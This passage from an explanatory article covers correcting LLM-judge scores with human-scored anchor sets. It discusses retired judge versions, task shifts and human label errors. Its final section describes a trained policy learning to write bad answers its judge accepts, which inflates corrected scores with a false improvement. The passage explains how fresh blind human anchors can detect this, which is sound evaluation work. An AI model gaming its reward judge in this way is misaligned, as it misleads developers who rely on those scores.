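The evaluator should also keep the old version's scores. Partway through the audit, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's, so the model could no longer score anything for them. After such a withdrawal, an evaluator can compare the old and new versions only if the old one has already scored the anchor set. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to record a judge's version, the date they used it, and a plan for maintaining or retiring the evaluation.

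### New tasks and faulty human scores

A correction measured for a judge on one task may not apply to another, even when the judge's version stays the same. Between the Portuguese and English essays, judges' severity changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The cause is uncertain because the essays differed in language, type, rubric and graders. A change of 0.84 would be about 150 points on the Portuguese scale, which is as large as most of the gaps the correction was meant to remove. An evaluator who changes the task or the rubric needs new anchors.

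Correction also brings the human graders' errors on the anchors into the corrected scores. Suppose 60 of 100 anchors are good and the judge grades all 100 correctly, but the human graders wrongly fail six of the good ones. By their labels, the judge passes six bad answers, so its measured specificity is 40 out of 46, or 87%. The formula then lowers the pass rate from the correct 60% to 54%. When two groups of people disagree as much as Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers did, the evaluator has to choose which group the judge should match before applying the correction.

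### Training on a corrected score

The corrections above can improve a report about a model, but they help much less when training a policy. Normalizing rewards within a group already cancels any uniform shift or rescaling of the scores, so applying one beforehand changes nothing. A judge that overrates long answers will still reward the policy for writing them.

Training can also make the correction itself wrong. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% before training, and 60% of the policy's answers are good. The judge passes 66%, and the formula correctly turns this into 60%. During training the policy learns to write bad answers that the judge accepts, and specificity on its answers falls to 50%. The share of good answers hasn't changed, but the judge now passes 74%. With the old specificity, the formula gives

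> (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 73%

and so shows a 13-point improvement that never happened. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but the change it assumes resembles what Mahmoud and colleagues saw when GPT-4o mini was the training judge.

Rescoring old anchors wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge hasn't changed and would give those answers the same scores as before. The developer has to take new anchors from the policy's latest answers and have people score them without seeing the judge's verdicts. A random sample shows how far the judge's sensitivity and specificity have moved. The developer should also check the highest-scoring answers separately, because training makes them more common.
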